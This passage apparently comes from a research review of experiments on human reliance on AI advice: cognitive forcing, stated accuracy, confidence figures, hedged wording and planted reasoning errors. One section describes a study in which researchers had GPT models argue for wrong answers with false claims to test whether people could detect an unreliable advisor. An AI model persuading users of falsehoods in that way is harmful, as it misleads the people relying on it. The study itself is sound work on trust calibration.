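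Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, first brought cognitive forcing to prominence in research on AI advice. In a task about food choices, people over-relied on the AI less with cognitive forcing than when they only saw explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. People with a high *need for cognition*, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more. The experiment used several forcing designs, including one that showed an explanation only on request. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that the published results combine the designs, so it is unclear how well each one worked.

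The skin-diagnosis experiment directly tested whether the order of judgement and advice matters. Half the participants made a diagnosis before they saw the aid's answer, and the other half saw the answer first and later reconsidered the case with it hidden. The two groups' final accuracy did not clearly differ. Seeing the advice first seemed to make more people deferential. The largest increase was 19 percentage points, among physicians who saw GPT-4V's explanations, but with about 19 physicians in each group, that is only three or four people. Xu and colleagues call the results "clear evidence" for letting clinicians decide first, which is much too strong a claim.

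### Advice on request or after a disagreement

People can also work alone by default and see advice only in some cases. Kokje and colleagues tested this arrangement in three experiments in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. Few people can fully explain such judgements, so they rely heavily on intuition. The advice came from a face-recognition program that was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often.

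In the first experiment, 80 people saw the recommendation automatically for half of the pairs. For the other half, they saw it only if they asked, which they did 27 percent of the time. When the program was right, people were slightly less accurate if they had to ask for its answer, because they sometimes missed advice that would have corrected them. When it was wrong, they seemed to do better if they had to ask, though this could be due to chance. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they tended to ask when they were unsure.

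In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the recommendation but sometimes had to request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 12 percent of right recommendations and 20 percent of wrong ones, so they had some sense of which recommendations to doubt. After seeing the score, they followed the recommendation less often, which made them less accurate when the program was right. There were too few errors to tell whether this helped when the program was wrong.

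The third experiment tested a stricter design on 86 people. For some pairs, participants saw the recommendation and the faces together. For others, they answered first and saw the recommendation only if it differed from their answer. The table gives each outcome as a share of all cases.

| Outcome | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
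| Followed wrong advice they had seen | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the program's error alone and saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| Right final answer | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed or selective advice can reduce overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice. The first two experiments fit this conclusion better than the third. In the third, people agreed with the advice less often when it appeared only after they had given a different answer. We would expect less agreement in those cases even if the design had no effect on their judgement.

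Across all cases in the third experiment, people with the stricter design rejected correct advice less often. Their final answers matched the program's errors slightly more often, in 2.8 percent of cases compared with 2.1 percent. In most of these cases, the participant and the program had made the same error independently, and the design gave people no reason to look at the face again. Overall accuracy did not clearly differ between the two designs.

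People used their intuition fairly well when the program contradicted them. They corrected 59 percent of their errors after right advice and kept 84 percent of their right answers against wrong advice. This gives a $d'$, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, of about 1.2, compared with about 0.43 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Face matching may be easier to judge a second time because both photographs stay on the screen and the user can compare them again.

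The program was right in 64 percent of these disagreements and participants were right in 68 percent, so they did better than if they had always switched to its answer. But they were no more confident when they switched to a right answer than when they made a mistake, and were more confident when they rejected wrong advice. They couldn't have known that the program was usually right when it contradicted them, because the researchers had told them only that it could make mistakes.

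## What stated reliability and wording do to reliance

People in the face-matching experiments might have rejected correct advice less often if they had known the program's overall accuracy, which is the same for every case. An aid can also show a certainty for a particular answer, like the 31 percent next to the verdict on the windmill claim. Or its text can express certainty or doubt without a number, through words like "clearly" or "possibly".

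These signals are useful in different ways. In the earlier example, the user is 80 percent sure of every answer and right in 80 of 100 cases, while the aid is right in 75. A user who knows only the aid's overall accuracy should always keep their own answer.

Suppose the aid also gives a percentage with each answer. It gives 95 percent for half of its answers and 55 percent for the other half, and both figures are accurate. The user should follow the aid at 95 percent and keep their own answer at 55 percent. They will then be right 87.5 times out of 100 on average, although the aid is no more accurate than before.

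Users can judge from an aid's overall accuracy how sure they must be before they overrule it. A certainty figure for each answer can also show them which answers to doubt. Confident or hesitant wording can do this too, but only if it differs between right and wrong answers. If "clearly" is equally common in both, users should ignore it.

### Stated and observed accuracy

People can learn an aid's overall accuracy by being told it or by seeing how often the aid is right. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested both in randomised experiments with lay people, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They measured trust with a questionnaire and by how often people changed their prediction to match a model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could change depending on the accuracy people observed.

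People have good reason to revise a stated accuracy figure after seeing the aid at work, because an aid may do worse on new cases than in testing. But a short record is only a rough guide to accuracy. If an aid is right 75 percent of the time, someone who watches it for ten cases has a 22 percent chance of seeing six or fewer right answers and a 24 percent chance of seeing nine or more.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97, 76 or 3 percent of the time, and varied how faithfully the explanations reflected what the classifier did. The study scored trust by how far people moved towards the classifier and away from the truth. Accuracy influenced trust more than faithfulness did, and every version of a more accurate classifier scored higher than every version of a less accurate one. People were therefore most easily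 misled by the most accurate classifier.

A stated accuracy figure can also raise trust when it should lower it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people doing a deception-detection task trusted a program more when they read that it was 50 percent accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. The task had two possible answers, so 50 percent accuracy is no better than guessing. Perhaps people took any figure as a sign that someone had tested the program.

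Trust fell when the researchers also explained the stated accuracy as a frequency, the number of right answers in a given number of cases. With this explanation, people trusted a program with a stated accuracy of 50 percent about as much as one with no stated accuracy. They should have trusted it less, unless they had assumed that a program of unknown accuracy was no better than chance.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or the accuracy of people and the system together.

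### An assistant that was always wrong

Chatbot users rarely know how accurate the model is on the kind of question they ask, so they have to judge it from experience. Jones and colleagues tested how well people do this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of them with an advisor by text message and answered those five again. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

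The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant. Only some participants were told the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

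| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant sure, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

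Without feedback, the model's record made no clear difference to how often it persuaded people. It was about as persuasive after arguing for four wrong answers in a row as after arguing for four right ones.

With feedback, people adjusted, but they still often followed the always-wrong model. In the first experiment, they accepted its answer in 56 percent of first conversations where it contradicted them, and in 35 percent of such fourth conversations. The figure rose to 61 percent in the fifth, probably because they were less sure about that question. In the fourth experiment, people accepted GPT-5's answer in 83 percent of first conversations where it contradicted them. People therefore started with high trust in these models and lost it when they learned of errors.

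As a simple benchmark, suppose a user initially considers an advisor equally likely to have any accuracy from 0 to 100 percent. After the advisor gets four out of four answers wrong, the user should estimate its accuracy at one in six. If the advisor then contradicts the user on a two-option question, the user should become more confident in their own answer. Most people in the first experiment switched to the model's answer instead. Many had probably used good chatbots before, which would justify lowering their estimate more slowly. The model was also right in about half of these fifth conversations.

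Feedback also made people more likely to follow a model's errors if its record was good. In the third experiment, 67 percent of people who had received feedback gave up a right answer in the fifth conversation with the model that had always been right before, compared with 38 percent of those who had received none.

This may have been reasonable. The questions were tricky, and 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. After four right answers out of four, the benchmark estimate of the model's accuracy is 83 percent. A user who is right 55 percent of the time should switch when this model contradicts them, because their own answer then has only a 20 percent chance of being right. Participants could infer from the record that the model was usually right, but not whether it was right on the fifth question.

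People noticed some errors without feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback accepted 81 percent of the right answers that contradicted them and 48 percent of the wrong ones. When the model gave an answer with no conversation, they accepted 25 percent of right answers and 32 percent of wrong ones. The arguments seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they also made people much more likely to switch to the model's answer.

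This ability depended on having a firm view. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that models arguing for the truth persuaded people more often than models arguing against it, by about 17 percentage points among people who were 90 percent confident and about 1 point among those who were 50 percent confident. People without feedback resisted some false arguments but were no less likely to follow the same model afterwards.

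The experiments lasted only five short conversations, and participants earned nothing for right answers. The model was also trying to persuade people of wrong answers, which it wouldn't be doing when it makes an ordinary mistake. People could learn more over months of use, but only if they eventually find out which answers were wrong.

### Certainty in the case at hand

A certainty figure could give users a warning that a track record can't. But it is useful only if answers with a high figure are right more often, and users may not know whether they are.

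Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showed people a model's stated accuracy and its confidence in individual predictions, and later let them observe its performance. The model's confidence affected how accurate people thought it was, but its stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect on whether they followed its predictions, especially once they had seen it perform.

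It can be sensible to discount a model's confidence figures when its overall accuracy is low. Rechkemmer and Yin give the example of a model that is 60 percent accurate and reports 0.9 confidence in a prediction. If it reports 0.9 for most of its predictions, many of those figures must be too high, and users should discount them. If it reports 0.9 only occasionally, the figure may be accurate and very useful. Users need to know how often the model has been right when it reported 0.9, which they can't work out from overall accuracy alone.

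The experiments with language models provide little evidence on whether users can apply a certainty figure case by case. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, the medical students who saw probabilities also saw the name of a second drug. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, every group saw a certainty score. These designs can't isolate the effect of the figure.

### Hedged and confident wording

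Chatbots usually express doubt in words. Sunnie Kim, who later led the experiment on explanations and source links, tested how people respond to such wording with other colleagues in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine's answers contained first-person doubts such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

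In a later study of 68 people, *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied whether a language model's reasoning was correct, whether it sounded certain or uncertain, and whether it appeared at once, after a delay or on request. People followed the advice more often when the reasoning was correct or sounded certain, and less often when it sounded uncertain. The timing had no significant effect, but a study this small could easily miss one.

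People in this experiment responded to the quality of the reasoning as well as to its tone. But we can't tell from an overall fall in the use of uncertain-sounding advice whether people rejected mostly wrong advice or a mixture of right and wrong advice.

### Planted errors

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes in a language model's reasoning harder to notice. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by step-by-step reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V wrote the original reasoning. The researchers left some of it intact and planted errors in the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They also changed the wording to sound hedged, neutral or confident.

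Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system. In the table, a verdict is right if it matches the label in the collection the researchers took the situations from. These labels are a less certain standard than the answer to a maze, because people can reasonably disagree about morals.

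| Reasoning | Reported an error, verdict right | Reported an error, verdict wrong | Agreement, verdict right | Agreement, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, probably because the reader has no false sentence to spot. They were also the most common kind of error in the unaltered reasoning of six current models.

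People reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even when the reasoning was sound. Disagreeing with a verdict therefore seems to have made people more suspicious of the reasoning in general. Trust also correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (.82).

When the reasoning was flawed, people who missed the error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, close to the ratings for sound reasoning (4.21 and 3.23). People who reported an error gave lower ratings, averaging 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust.

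This doesn't show that noticing the error made people trust the system less. Some may have disliked the verdict first and then looked for a fault. People who had just reported an error may also have felt they should give low ratings to be consistent. And high agreement isn't a mistake if flawed reasoning leads to the right verdict, as it did in about half of these cases.

Participants reported errors 50.4 percent of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0 percent when it was neutral and 40.5 percent when it was confident. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people examine reasoning less critically. But these rates seem to include reasoning with no planted error, since people reported errors in about 58 percent of the flawed reasoning alone. Part of the drop could therefore come from people reporting fewer errors where none had been planted.

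Tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust. Average agreement with the verdict was 3.78 with confident wording and 3.85 with neutral wording, although we might expect confident wording to increase agreement if it hides errors. There is clearer evidence that tone changed how often people complained about the reasoning than that it changed whether they accepted the answer.

### Companions, tools and machines

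People also form expectations of an aid before they use it, for example from advertising or the news. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these expectations affect reliance. The study assigned 604 people to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video presented language models as companions with intentions, another as tools for particular tasks, and the third as machines that generate text by a mechanical process.

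Participants then answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional assistant from the earlier study of explanations and links. GPT-4o had written Theta's answers in advance. Half of the answers were right. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves.

The companion video made people more likely to believe that language models have mental capacities such as intentions, but it did not clearly change how often they agreed with Theta. Agreement was 76.6 percent after the companion video, 74.4 percent after the tool video, 75.1 percent after the machine video and 75.8 percent without a video. In a separate study with 470 people, those who saw the companion video reported less trust in language models' output than those who saw the tool video.

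The machine video had a narrower effect. Participants overall agreed with contradictory answers 62 percent of the time, on average, and with consistent ones 85 percent of the time. Among people who had seen the machine video, the gap was wider, at 57 percent and 87 percent. They seem to have paid more attention to contradictions without becoming more sceptical of Theta in general.

In this experiment, noticing a contradiction didn't help people choose the right answer, because the researchers had made contradictory answers right as often as consistent ones. Noticing one could help in everyday use if models contradict themselves more often when they are wrong. The videos' effects might fade with time, which the experiment couldn't show because participants used Theta soon after watching them.

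### Selective doubt or general caution

An aid's overall accuracy mostly changes how readily people follow it in every case. This is often the right response, but a good record also makes people more likely to follow the aid's occasional errors. If people were more cautious about all of the aid's advice, they would avoid some of these errors but also reject some correct advice. Users who are right less often than the aid would usually lose more right answers than they gained.

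Hedging may reduce reliance on wrong answers in particular, and the 2024 medical experiment is the best evidence for this. Whether it preserves reliance on right answers depends on when the aid hedges. The effect of a certainty figure likewise depends on when the aid gives a high or low one. In the worked example, the user gained 7.5 right answers per 100 cases because the aid was right much more often at 95 percent than at 55 percent. If it had been right 75 percent of the time at both figures, following the same rule would have given the user 77.5 right answers, fewer than the 80 they would have got by ignoring the aid.
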